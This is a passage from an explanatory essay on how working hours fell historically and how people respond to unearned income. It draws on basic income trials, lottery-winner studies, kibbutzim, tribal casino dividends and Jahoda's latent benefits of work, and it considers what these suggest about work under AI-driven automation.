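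Even if wealth caused most of the decline, the precedent differs from full automation because children who left the factories were still supported by their parents' wages. If machines take over the parents' jobs too, nobody in the household earns a wage. Barnett and colleagues accept that wages would collapse and expect investments, property and government transfers to replace them. They point out that public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35%. This shows that rich countries can support many people who do not work, but they have done so while most other adults were working and paying taxes.

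For adult hours there is better evidence on the role of wealth. Huberman and Minns used a survey by the US Department of Labor covering several countries between 1870 and 1900. Men whose wages were 10% higher worked about 1% less, or some 35 minutes a week. They then used the relation between hours, wages and sex in those years to predict the working week a century later. The predictions were surprisingly close, even though the relation dated from before the welfare state. For Europe in 1970 the predicted week was 43.4 hours and the actual one 42.5. The prediction for America, Canada and Australia was less accurate, at 42.3 hours against an actual 39.4.

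Wages cannot explain the timing, however. In Europe the average week fell from 57.9 hours in 1913 to 47.8 in 1929. If a 10% rise in wages cuts the week by 1%, wages would have had to rise about sixfold in those 16 years, and they rose far less. Just after the First World War, governments across most of the Western world introduced the eight-hour day. Rising incomes may have made people want shorter hours for decades, but the new laws shortened the week for many workers at once.

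Giving workers the vote probably helped to produce such laws. Belgium, which had the longest working year in Huberman and Minns's data in 1870, gave all men the vote in 1893 and then passed a series of laws shortening the week. Across Europe, countries where more men could vote tended to have shorter hours. The estimates imply that if the Netherlands had matched France's turnout in 1880, its working week would have been about two hours shorter. That result is statistically weak, since one at least as strong would appear about one time in seven even if voting made no difference.

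The evidence on whether unions shortened working hours is mixed. Before 1913 few workers belonged to one, and Huberman and Minns find no effect. After 1950, countries with more union members had shorter working years. In their estimate for weekly hours by industry after 1970, higher union membership went with very slightly longer hours, although they interpret the result as showing that labor's strength shortened the week.

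Law also made gains harder to reverse. Some American employers offered paid vacations in the 1920s, partly to win workers away from unions. After the Depression, more than half of 300 firms in one survey had suspended or dropped these vacations. European workers often gained their holidays through legislation, and by 2000 they averaged 36 days off a year, compared with 20 in the United States.

Huberman and Minns doubt that the United States could bring its working hours down to European levels by copying European policy. They think North Americans and Australians have been more willing to work long hours since about 1900, perhaps because they lived closer to their jobs. They compare America in 1910 with France in 1950, when the two had similar incomes, and find that the American working year was 30% longer. But the eight-hour day was introduced between those dates, so the comparison cannot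 separate willingness to work from the effect of a law. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses New Zealand's history to defend government action on hours against their argument.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, provided there were no major wars or major population growth. The "economic problem", meaning the struggle for subsistence, might then be solved. He thought most people would still need to do a little work to be content, and proposed sharing out the remaining work in three-hour daily shifts, or 15 hours a week. He expected this to postpone for a long time the problem of filling so much leisure.

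Keynes based his argument on a distinction between two kinds of need. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food and warmth, whatever their neighbors have. They feel relative needs only because meeting those needs puts them above others. Keynes admitted that relative needs might be insatiable, since they rise with everyone's income. But he thought absolute needs would soon be satisfied, and that people would then prefer to spend their energy on other things.

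Keynes predicted economic growth well but expected working hours to fall much further than they did. American output per person had more than quadrupled by 2000, despite a world war. British workers' annual hours fell by 27%, from 2,257 in 1929 to 1,653 in 2000, but a 15-hour week would have required a fall of about two thirds. Gilmore's figures show that the decline in weekly hours nearly stopped in rich countries. Once output per person passes about $20,000, the manufacturing week stays close to 40 hours, even as a country gets richer.

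One of economists' explanations for the fall in working hours starts with two opposite effects of a raise. Suppose someone works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour and her pay doubles. She could now earn the same $800 in 20 hours, which is a reason to work less. But each hour she takes off now costs her $40, which is a reason to work more. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that the first effect has been only slightly stronger than the second. If hours fall by 0.2% for each 1% rise in pay, she would cut her week to just under 35 hours and earn nearly $1,400, so she would take most of her raise as money.

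Another explanation is that Keynes underestimated relative needs. People use raises partly to buy houses in better school districts, but if every family in the area gets a raise, house prices go up. People may also work long hours to get ahead. If two colleagues want the same promotion and each works five extra hours a week, neither gains an advantage or can safely stop. Huberman and Minns found that larger wage gaps went with longer hours in the United States and Canada before 1900, but with shorter hours in Britain, Belgium, Denmark and Italy. The effect of inequality therefore seems to depend on the place.

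Firms can be stuck in the same way. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that competition can keep workers from benefiting even when new technology makes them more productive. A company that uses its productivity gains to give workers Fridays off has higher costs than a rival that uses them to cut prices. If this is the main obstacle to shorter hours, many people would prefer to work less than they do, and a rule that applies to every firm could make them better off.

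Average hours per adult in the United States barely changed after 1950 because many more women took paid jobs, which offset a continuing fall in hours per worker. Boppart and Krusell also point out that median wages there have hardly grown for decades, so many workers never got the higher pay that was expected to let them work less.

#### How long it would take

Boppart and Krusell's theory makes it possible to ask when the 15-hour week might arrive. Suppose that hours fall by 0.2% for every 1% rise in productivity, and that pay keeps pace with productivity. To get from 40 hours to 15, productivity must rise by a factor of

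(40 / 15)⁵ ≈ 135.

The power is five because 1 / 0.2 = 5. A 135-fold rise takes about 250 years at 2% growth a year and about 50 years at 10%. No advanced economy has sustained 10% growth, but some people expect it from AI.

The figure of 0.2 is close to the estimate of 0.184 that Boppart and Krusell quote from American household data. With 2% growth, that estimate implies that hours fall by 0.365% a year, in line with the 0.3% to 0.5% they find across countries over the long run. Huberman and Minns's estimate from the 19th century is lower. The result is very sensitive to which figure is used.

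| Fall in hours for each 1% rise in productivity | Rise in productivity needed | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 135-fold | 250 | 50 |
| 0.184% (quoted by Boppart and Krusell) | 210-fold | 270 | 56 |
| 0.106% (Huberman and Minns) | 10,000-fold | 470 | 97 |

A rival theory implies that growth alone would never bring the 15-hour week. It assumes that people must first earn a fixed amount to subsist. The poor work very long hours to earn it, and hours fall quickly as wages rise. Once people can earn it in a small part of the day, further raises barely change their hours. Boppart and Krusell acknowledge that this model implies flat hours in the future, whatever happens to productivity. Gilmore's finding that rich countries cluster around 40 hours fits the model well.

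Both theories concern people whose extra income comes from higher wages. If it came from a transfer or a dividend instead, an hour off would mean giving up no more pay than before, so only the first of the two effects would operate and people should cut their hours faster. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models hours as falling by about 0.3% for each 1% rise in consumption at a fixed wage. On that assumption, consumption would need to rise only about 26-fold to bring about a 15-hour week. How the income from automation is distributed could therefore affect hours as much as how fast the economy grows.

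### What shorter hours did to wellbeing

There is no direct measure of how the fall in working hours affected factory workers' wellbeing, because nobody surveyed their life satisfaction in 1870. Cutting a 65-hour week by a third very likely made people better off. Studies of wellbeing cover only later, smaller cuts from a week of around 40 hours.

Laws that shorten the working week are useful for research because they also reach people who did not ask for shorter hours. France cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35, beginning in 2000 with larger firms. In *The Shorter Workweek and Worker Wellbeing* (2019), Anthony Lepinteur studied this law and a similar one in Portugal, comparing workers who were affected with workers who were not. In both countries, those affected became more satisfied with their jobs and their leisure.

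Japan cut its legal working week from 48 hours to 40 between 1988 and 1997, and South Korea cut its own from 44 to 40 starting in 2004, both in stages. In *Does Labor Legislation Benefit Workers?* (2017), Daniel Hamermesh, Daiji Kawaguchi and Jungmin Lee found signs that life satisfaction rose among the workers the laws were most likely to affect. But Robert Rudolf, who followed Korean workers over time in *Work Shorter, Be Happier?* (2014), found that they became happier with their hours and no happier with their jobs or their lives. He suspected that employers had squeezed the same work into less time. These studies suggest that people like having the extra time, but that any effect on their life satisfaction is small and uncertain.

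The largest trial of a four-day week reported bigger gains. Fan, Schor and colleagues studied 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries for *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being*, published in July 2025. Each organization first reorganized its work to make it more efficient, then ran a six-month trial without cutting pay. Employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health after the trial than before it, while staff at 12 companies that had not changed their hours showed no such pattern, according to Common Dreams' *Largest Trial Yet Finds Four-Day Workweek Boosts Worker Well-Being*.

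According to Allwork.Space's *This Four-Day Workweek Study Proves Less Hours Can Mean More Productivity* (2025), 67% of participants felt less burned out and 38% slept better, but fewer than half (41%) said their mental health had improved. People whose hours fell by eight or more a week gained the most, as one would expect if the shorter hours were the cause. The lead researcher, Wen Fan, told Scientific American for *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* that she had wondered whether people would rush to fit five days of work into four and end up more stressed, but that their stress fell. Dolan (2025), in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*, reports that better sleep and a stronger sense of being able to do the job explained much of the improvement.

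The trial's main weakness is that the companies volunteered. HealthDay reports the researchers' warning that firms already interested in a four-day week may have treated their staff better to begin with. The comparison group was small, and companies were not assigned to it at random. The organizations also changed how they worked while cutting hours, so fewer pointless meetings may explain some of the improvement. Employees who hoped to keep their free day had a reason to say that it was doing them good. 4 Day Week Global, which promotes the four-day week, invited the researchers to study the trials, and they thank its staff among their partners in an earlier draft, *Does work time reduction improve workers' well-being?* (2023).

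Participants also received five days' pay for four days' work, a 25% raise per day worked, so the trial cannot show how people would feel about a four-day week at four days' pay.

### The same fall in hours, shared or unshared

In April 2026 Tabarrok asked readers of his blog, Marginal Revolution, to imagine that AI would cause 40% unemployment, and then that it would bring a three-day week. The first sounds catastrophic and the second wonderful, but both cut total working hours by the same amount. If 100 people each work 40 hours a week, they work 4,000 hours in total. A 40% cut leaves 2,400 hours, which could mean 60 people working 40 hours and 40 working none, or all 100 working 24 hours.

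Total pay can also be the same in both cases. Suppose the 100 people earned $30 an hour, or $120,000 a week in total, and automation raises hourly pay to $50. Under the three-day week, everyone still earns $1,200 and has two more days off. Under mass unemployment, 60 people earn $2,000 and 40 earn nothing. If hourly pay stays at $30 because the gains go to the owners of the machines, everyone on the three-day week earns $720. So a three-day week is good news only if higher hourly pay or some other income makes up for the lost days.

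Tabarrok finds the history reassuring because American hours have fallen by about 40% since 1870 without a matching rise in unemployment. But that took well over a century, and in Europe hours fell fastest after the eight-hour laws. It is not clear that today's employers are inclined to cut hours. Lichtenberg quotes a technology executive at the data company Dun & Bradstreet whose eight-hour task now takes two hours, and who said, "now I can get 20 hours of work." The missing white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute counted in 2026 also fit the unemployment half of Tabarrok's comparison better than the shorter-hours half, because most of the shortfall came from people whom employers never hired.

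An employer might prefer 60 full-time workers to 100 part-timers because each extra person needs training, equipment and a briefing on the previous day's work. Each also has to commute. Krusell, Olsson and Boppart (2017), in *Labor Supply in the Future*, expect these fixed costs to reduce the share of people who work at all as productivity grows. They have in mind people who choose to stop working, which is good for those who can afford it. But the same costs make it harder for someone who needs the wage to find part-time work.

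Public rules can have the opposite effect. Early unemployment insurance in continental Europe paid workers whose employers had put them on short weeks, while the American and Canadian schemes excluded such workers. Huberman and Minns think this is one reason why European firms more often cut everyone's hours in a recession, whereas American firms laid people off. Volkswagen and Bell Canada both tried sharing out the work in a downturn in the early 1990s. Volkswagen's scheme succeeded, but Bell Canada dropped its scheme within a year, after workers with little experience of short weeks showed no enthusiasm for it.

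Tabarrok proposes declaring an "AI dividend" in the form of more public holidays. If a holiday applied to every employer, no company would lose ground to competitors by closing. But more holidays would not help the 40 people in his first scenario, who have no work.

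## What people do when they no longer need the wage

Working hours fell in the 19th and 20th centuries while almost everyone still needed a wage. If people stopped needing one, some would leave work altogether and others would carry on. The hours people work today are a poor guide to how many would do each.

### Two people with the same working week

Suppose a person has *T* hours a week to divide between a job and free time. She works *h* of them at a wage of *w* an hour, and she also has *y* a week in unearned income. She picks the number of hours that maximizes

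*a* ln(*wh* + *y*) + *b* ln(*T* − *h*) + *mh*.

The first term is the value of what she can buy, and the second is the value of her free time. Both use logarithms, so each extra dollar or free hour is worth a little less to her than the one before. The last term is what she gets from the work itself, so *m* now stands for how much she likes an hour of work rather than the cost of a decent life.

Anna and Ben each have 100 hours a week once they have slept and washed, and *b* is 1 for both. Ben works only for the money, with *a* = 2/3 and *m* = 0. Anna cares less about what money buys but likes her job, with *a* = 1/6 and *m* = 1/80. If income is counted in hours of pay, so that *w* is 1, each of them adds hours until one more hour of work brings exactly as much as the free hour it costs:

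*a* / (*h* + *y*) + *m* = 1 / (100 − *h*).

Without unearned income, Ben and Anna both work 40 hours. The left side of the equation is (2/3)/40 = 1/60 for Ben and 1/240 + 1/80 = 1/60 for Anna. Their contracts are the same, so their employer would see a difference between them only if they had unearned income.

| Unearned income, in hours of pay a week | Anna's hours | Ben's hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
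| 20 | 35.5 | 28 |
| 40 | 32.4 | 16 |
| 67 | 29.7 | 0 |
| So much that the wage stops mattering | 20 | 0 |

When Ben and Anna each get unearned income equal to 20 hours' pay, Ben's earnings fall by 60 cents for every dollar he receives, and Anna's fall by less than 25 cents. Ben quits once his unearned income reaches about one and two-thirds times his old pay, while Anna never works less than 20 hours.

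However, Anna would need an employer who offers 20 hours. If every job required 40, she would narrowly prefer to quit once money no longer mattered, because 40 hours of work she likes are worth 0.50 to her and the free time they use up is worth 0.51. Ben has the same problem at a lower income. If he received 40 hours' pay without having to work, he would like to work 16 hours, but he would choose not to work at all if every job required 40.

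### A thousand dollars a month for three years

From November 2020 to October 2023, two nonprofits gave 1,000 people in northern Illinois and north central Texas $1,000 a month without conditions. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared them with 2,000 similar people who got $50 a month. The amounts were assigned at random, so any later difference between the groups was very probably due to the money. The trial is usually named after the research organization OpenResearch. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, and their household income averaged about $29,900, which the larger payment raised by around 40%.

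According to the paper's September 2025 revision, recipients worked 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in work. Their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower, or roughly 5%. Partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did. For every dollar of payments, the household's other income fell by around 29 cents and the recipient's own by around 16 cents.

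Most of this fall came from people who had no job. If 3.9% of people each give up a 40-hour week, the average falls by about 1.6 hours, enough to account for the whole change. Spells without a job averaged 7.8 months in the comparison group and were 0.8 months longer among recipients. Like Ben, many of these people may have wanted shorter hours that nobody offered. Of the participants who had jobs at the start, 44% said they would prefer to work more hours or fewer.

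The 16-cent figure is closer to Anna's response than to Ben's, but it doesn't show that most recipients like their work. A group of people like Ben could also have produced it, since they knew from the start that the payments would end after three years and that an employer might not take them back. The employment gap between the two groups widened over most of the trial, then began to narrow near the end, when recipients were looking for work more actively.

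Participants used a phone app to record how they spent one random weekday and one random weekend day each month. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They also did a little more traveling other than commuting and spent more time on their finances. Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even small increases in time spent on child care, exercise or self-improvement. Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026), in *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, likewise found little change in how couples divided the work at home.

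Supporters of such payments often hope that people will use them to find better jobs or start businesses. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but not significantly more likely to do it, and their jobs were no better than the comparison group's. Recipients in their 20s may have enrolled in more education, but the evidence for this is weak. Vivalt and colleagues point out that recipients could have used the money in many ways and chose to spend part of it on time away from work, which suggests that they value that time highly.

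The money also improved wellbeing, but only for a while. In the first year recipients were more satisfied with their lives and with particular parts of them, such as their standard of living, and reported a better balance of good and bad feelings. By the second year these gains had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant, and by the third the two groups were about level. Vivalt and colleagues see this as an example of the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people to get used to an improvement and return to their earlier level of happiness. Another possible reason is that the pandemic was at its worst in the first year, when extra money may have been especially comforting. Recipients may also have started to worry about the payments ending. The trial can't separate these explanations.

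Recipients also came to value work more than the comparison group did, and to think less of people who don't work. This result is harder to interpret. Perhaps some recipients felt a need to show that the money had not made them lazy. Three years of unearned income did not weaken the norm that able adults should have a job.

### Why other American pilots look better

Most American pilots have produced better employment figures. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, counts at least 122 such pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash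 payments, goes further and concludes that cash strengthens employment. It covers more than 40 pilots and reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of programs.

The memo draws on firsthand reports and less rigorous studies as well as randomized trials. The OpenResearch figures show how misleading it can be to follow recipients without a comparison group. Household income in that trial, excluding the payments, averaged about $30,000 beforehand. During the trial it averaged about $48,000 in the comparison group and $44,000 among recipients. Someone who followed only the recipients would have seen their income rise by about $14,000 and might have credited the cash. But incomes rose in both groups as participants grew older and the economy recovered from the pandemic, and the cash made recipients' incomes rise by about $4,000 less.

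The average over 30 randomized trials is better evidence, but the OpenResearch trial probably deserves more weight than most of them. It paid more money for longer than several of the better-known American trials, and 96% of participants answered the final survey. Vivalt and colleagues could also check many participants' answers against the records employers file for unemployment insurance. Employment fell by 6.6 percentage points in those records and 2.2 in the surveys, and the estimate of 3.9 combines the two. A pilot that relied on surveys alone might miss much of a fall in employment.

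### The German and Finnish trials

In Germany a payment of similar size seems to have done more lasting good. The association Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. About 140,000 private donors paid for the study, according to *Basic Income Pilot Project*, a page by DIW Berlin, the economic research institute that helped run it. The main analysis compares 107 recipients with 1,580 people who received no basic income. All were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone, and none was unemployed at the start. The money raised recipients' household income by 46% to 110%.

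*Basic Income and Labor Supply* reports that basic income payments had no effect on whether people had a job or how often they changed jobs. A few recipients moved to part-time work, but so few that this could be chance, and slightly more enrolled in training or education. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues report in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* that recipients saved about a third of the money and that their mental health improved. WU Vienna (2026), the university where one of the study's leaders works, describes the gains in wellbeing as lasting.

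The German study had only 107 recipients, so its result of "no effect" is not very precise. If about nine in ten of them would have had a job anyway, chance alone could move the share with a job by about six points in either direction. The German figures are consistent with no change and also with the 3.9-point fall in the American trial.

The German participants were unusual too. More than 2 million people applied to take part, according to the broadcaster DW, and people who apply to a basic income project may well be more enthusiastic about the idea than others. Recipients who know that donors and journalists hope for good news may also describe their lives more favorably. But the Germans were better placed than the Americans to benefit in the long term, because they had jobs and only themselves to support. They also saved part of the money, which they could fall back on after the payments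 ended.

Working hours fell slightly in the OpenResearch trial. This contradicts a claim by Michael Bohmeyer, the founder of Mein Grundeinkommen. Before the German results appeared, he argued in the Goethe-Institut's *Universal Basic Income* that no pilot anywhere had shown any sign of shorter working hours.

In a different kind of trial, Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, randomly chose 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 and paid them €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. This was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit they already received, but they no longer had to look for work and kept the money if they found a job. Few people could live decently on €560 a month in Finland, so the trial did not free anyone from needing a wage. It did mean that recipients could refuse a job without losing the money, unlike the man in the earlier example, whose benefit stops if he does.

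Hardly any recipients used the new freedom to avoid work. Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen found in *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022) that recipients' days in employment did not change significantly in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for people on ordinary benefits, so the difference is hard to interpret.

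In a phone survey near the end of the trial, recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group. Only about 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered, and no one had surveyed them before the trial, so the difference may partly reflect who chose to respond. People could plausibly feel better once the benefit office stopped checking on them, even with no more money than before.

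### Lottery winners

A lottery prize can last a lifetime, so work is closer to optional for winners than for anyone in these trials. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, 85% to 89% of winners kept working. The average prize in 2026 dollars ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American ones.

These averages describe very different situations. At a return of 4%, $400,000 yields $16,000 a year, so a typical Swedish winner still needed a wage. A prize of $7.2 million yields $288,000 a year. The American winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, which would support most people comfortably for life. A few enormous prizes can pull up an average, so some of these winners probably won much less. Even so, it seems that many people who could easily have stopped working kept working.

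Winners were more likely to stay in work if it was central to their identity or they found their job rewarding, and older winners were more likely to retire. Many changed how much they worked. In Sweden, some took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours. Over their lifetimes, winners spend about 11% of the money on free time, according to Chan and colleagues. Most winners behaved like Anna in the model.

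Not every lottery study finds such small changes. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found that American winners cut their work by more than recipients in the OpenResearch trial did, and about half of the response came from people who stopped working altogether. Researchers seldom see how winners spend the prize, so they usually assume that winners spread it over the rest of their lives. Under that assumption, a 30-year-old in the OpenResearch trial would have spent only about 10% of the payments during the three years, but recipients spent nearly all of the money as it arrived. If winners also spend faster than researchers assume, the 11% is too low an estimate of how they respond to each year's extra income.

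Lottery winners also seem to keep their gains in wellbeing for longer than the OpenResearch recipients. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that Swedish winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later, with smaller effects on happiness and mental health. This fits the distinction between life satisfaction and daily mood, and it suggests that people do not fully adapt to every gain. A large prize can permanently improve a person's circumstances, for example by paying off the mortgage, in a way that temporary monthly payments do not.

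### Would people leave their jobs for a guaranteed income?

In June and July 2026, the polling organization More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India for Jacobs's *What is Work For?* (2026). It asked the 7,106 who were in work whether they would quit for a guaranteed income of 60% of their salary, keeping benefits such as health care and pension. Each time someone refused, it raised the offer by ten percentage points, up to 120%.

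Slightly more than half would have quit by the time the offer reached 80%, and about three quarters by 100%. One in five refused even at 120%. Raising the offer from 100% to 120% persuaded only about five more people in a hundred, so those who still refused were probably not holding out for a little more money. The share who refused was 16% in Britain, 18% in the United States and Denmark, and 29% in India, where the online sample consisted mostly of graduates in office jobs.

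Jacobs also found that 23% of people who cared most about purpose, learning or contribution to society in a job refused every offer, compared with 14% of those who cared most about pay and benefits. Refusal was about as common among people with low incomes (21%) as among people with high incomes (22%). Some people may have refused because the income was tied to their present salary and they expected their pay to rise. That was probably not the main reason, because workers under 30, who should expect the largest raises, asked for the least.

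Three quarters of workers would leave their job if guaranteed their full salary, yet more than 85% of lottery winners, some of them far richer, kept working. Part of the explanation is that the two groups faced different choices. Jacobs's respondents could have the guaranteed income only if they gave up their job, and so their wage, whereas lottery winners who keep working have both the prize and the wage. Winners can also work less without quitting, while the survey offered only the present job or none.

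Anna and Ben show how much this matters. If they must choose between a 40-hour job and a guaranteed share *r* of their pay, they leave when

*a* ln *r* > ln(60/100) + 40*m*.

Ben accepts anything above about 46% of his pay, and Anna anything above about 94%. At 100% both accept, so Jacobs would record two people willing to leave. If each instead won a prize that paid the same sum every week for life, their preferences would be unchanged, but Anna would work 32 hours and Ben 16, and a lottery researcher would record two people who stayed in work.

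People who leave a job may also go on to work elsewhere, and lottery studies count a winner who changes jobs as still working. Jacobs separately asked what people would do if they lost their job and had a basic income. Even among those who cared most about pay, 39% said they would look for other paid work or start a business, though 79% also chose some form of leisure. Among those who cared most about status, 55% said they would look for work or start a business. People in the status group may see a guaranteed income as a chance to try something better, which would explain why they were the quickest to accept an offer.

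Some of the gap must come from the difference between what people say and what they do. Jacobs warns that nobody in the survey had to quit, and that respondents may have exaggerated their attachment to work because doing so had no consequences for them. They could also have understated it, because imagining leaving a job is easier than handing in one's notice. People who thought AI was likely to replace them asked for less money, perhaps because they doubted that the salary they were giving up would last. Lottery studies are based on real decisions, but only those of people who buy tickets.

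Together, these results suggest that most people would take a long break or a shorter week if they could afford it, and that a much smaller number would give up paid work for good. We cannot tell from them how small that number is. Perhaps a fifth of workers would find it hard to leave their current job for any reasonable sum.

### Communities where everyone shares the money

In the cases so far, nearly everyone around the recipients still worked. In a few communities, all the members have shared an income, and evidence from two of these communities suggests opposite conclusions.

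Kibbutzim are collective settlements in Israel, the first founded in 1910. For most of the 20th century, members pooled all their earnings and drew roughly equal allowances, whatever their job and however hard they worked. Since an extra hour earned a member almost nothing, the model predicts that Ben would not work at all and that Anna would work 20 hours. In *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), the economist Ran Abramitzky finds little sign that members shirked. If anything, they worked longer hours than other Israelis.

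Kibbutz members were not free to stop working, though. The kibbutz assigned them jobs, they ate in the same dining hall, and everyone knew who had missed the milking. The kibbutz replaced the personal wage with a very strong norm to work. Its example therefore shows that a community can get its work done without paying people for each hour, at least while it is small enough for neighbors to notice who isn't working. We can't tell from it what members would have done without that social pressure.

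Kibbutzim that shared income equally also struggled to keep members with better prospects elsewhere, and Abramitzky found that educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. After a debt crisis in the 1980s, most kibbutzim began to pay higher earners more, although richer kibbutzim were more likely to keep equal shares. A country that taxed skilled workers such as engineers heavily to fund an income floor might likewise lose some of them to other countries.

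The Shakopee Mdewakanton Sioux Community is a Native American tribe of a few hundred people near Minneapolis. In *$1 Million Each Year for All, as Long as Tribe's Luck Holds* (2012), Timothy Williams of The New York Times reported that each adult member received around $84,000 a month from the tribe's casinos. Stanley Crooks, the tribe's president, told him with a smile that unemployment was 99.2% and entirely voluntary. The figure did not come from a labor survey, but if it is even roughly right, members left paid work far more often than lottery winners do.

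The amount of money may explain some of the difference, since a million dollars a year is several times what the average American winner could draw from the prize. Timing probably matters too, because lottery winners were already in the middle of a career, with colleagues and habits, when the money arrived. A young member of the tribe grows up expecting the payments and may never start a career. Everyone they know is in the same position, so nobody will think it odd that they have no job. Unemployment figures also leave out unpaid activity, such as caring for relatives or serving the tribe. The casinos that fund the payments employ thousands of people who are not members.

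Smaller payments to a whole community have changed much less. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina began sharing casino profits with its members in 1996, at first a few thousand dollars a year for each adult. In *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010), Randall Akee and colleagues found that parents did not work less, and that children in the poorest families stayed in school about a year longer. The Alaska dividend covers an entire state, but it is also too small to live on. Citizens of the Gulf states have shared far more wealth, mostly through well-paid government jobs.

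### From one recipient to a whole society

An experiment in Kenya avoids two of the usual limits because it covers whole villages and some of the payments last for 12 years. The charity GiveDirectly gives every adult in those villages about 75 cents a day. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, in *Universal Basic Income* (2023), found no overall fall in work after about two years, although people moved from wage jobs to running their own small businesses. A little money can create work for a poor farmer by buying the stock to open a shop. In a rich country, most people need an employer rather than stock to sell, and 75 cents a day is far too little to replace a wage in either place.

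No trial has paid everyone in a large community enough to live on for life. Small payments are a poor guide to the effects of large ones because people's working hours don't fall at a steady rate as payments grow. In a hypothetical example, Anna works 4.5 fewer hours a week when she first gets 20 hours' pay. If she kept cutting at that rate, she would stop working at about 180 hours' pay, but she would still be working more than 20 hours a week at that point. Ben, another hypothetical worker, can only find jobs with 40-hour weeks. He keeps working full time when he gets 20 hours' pay but quits when he gets 40, so a trial that paid only the smaller sum would show no change in his hours.

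Temporary payments raise a similar difficulty. Someone who got $36,000 over three years and spread it evenly over the next 50 would have $720 a year, too little to give up a career for. The OpenResearch recipients did not spread the money out like that, but they still had to think about what they would live on in the fourth year. However, a temporary payment also gives people a reason to take time off while it lasts, because the same break will be harder to afford later. It is therefore unclear whether a permanent payment of the same size would lead people to work more or less than they did in the trial.

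The most important limit of the American and German trials is that donors and nonprofits paid for them, so recipients did not have to earn the money or pay extra tax to fund it. If a country funds an income floor by taxing wages, it taxes the same people who receive it, and they keep less of what they earn from each hour of work.

Suppose everyone in a society is like Ben, and they all want an income floor worth 10 hours' pay a week. If a donor gave one Ben that sum, he would cut his week from 40 hours to 34. If all the Bens fund it through a flat tax on wages, the rate has to be 32%, and each of them works about 31 hours. They can't fund a floor worth 20 hours' pay, because they work less as the tax rises, and the most it can raise is just under 13 hours' pay per person, at a rate of 56%. A researcher who gave one Ben 20 hours' pay would see him work 28 hours and might wrongly conclude that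 the society could afford to give everyone the same.

A society of Annas could fund the floor with a tax of about 66%. Each would receive 20 hours' pay and still work about 30 hours. These numbers depend on the formula, and real people are neither all Annas nor all Bens. But before the floor begins, the two societies look identical because everyone works 40 hours, and a trial funded with outside money would show only part of the difference between them.

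The calculation also assumes that human work produces all of the income. If machines produced enough and their owners paid for the floor, a wage earner would keep the whole wage, and the first table would describe the society as well as the individual. The Bens would live on the income from the machines, and their absence from work would matter only in jobs that machines could not do. Employers would have to raise wages, shorten the week or make the work more pleasant to fill those jobs. Vivalt and colleagues leave such effects to future research, because 1,000 people spread across two states are too few to change what any employer has to offer.

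## What a job gives besides pay

Many lottery winners keep their jobs when they could live on the prize, so they presumably get something from work besides the wage. The best-known account of these other benefits comes from Marie Jahoda, an Austrian social psychologist. She used the sociologist Robert Merton's distinction between an institution's intended and unintended effects. Pay is the manifest benefit of a job, the reason people give for working. Jahoda also listed five latent benefits, which are by-products.

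A job gives life a *time structure* by dividing the day, week and year into working time and free time. It brings regular *social contact* with people outside the family. It gives people *status*, because others respect someone who earns a living. It keeps them *active*, which Jahoda thought important because people tend to be idle unless someone else sets them goals. It also gives them a *shared purpose*, the sense of being useful as part of something larger than their own lives.

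Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* that Jahoda believed people need all five of these benefits to stay mentally healthy. She also believed that in modern societies only a job supplies them regularly and in sufficient amounts, so hobbies and volunteering cannot fully replace it. If she was right on both points, people living on a guaranteed income without a job would lack something they need, however high the income.

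### The village without work

Jahoda developed this theory decades after working as a young researcher in Marienthal, an industrial village near Vienna whose 1,500 inhabitants had lived off a single textile factory. Paul Lazarsfeld, who directed the research, wrote in 1932 that the factory had been shut for three years. He counted only eighty people who still had work, some of them helping to wind up the factory.

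According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), a history blog, the team collected records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people and meal records from 40 families over about six months. Another 80 people filled in time sheets showing how they spent their day.

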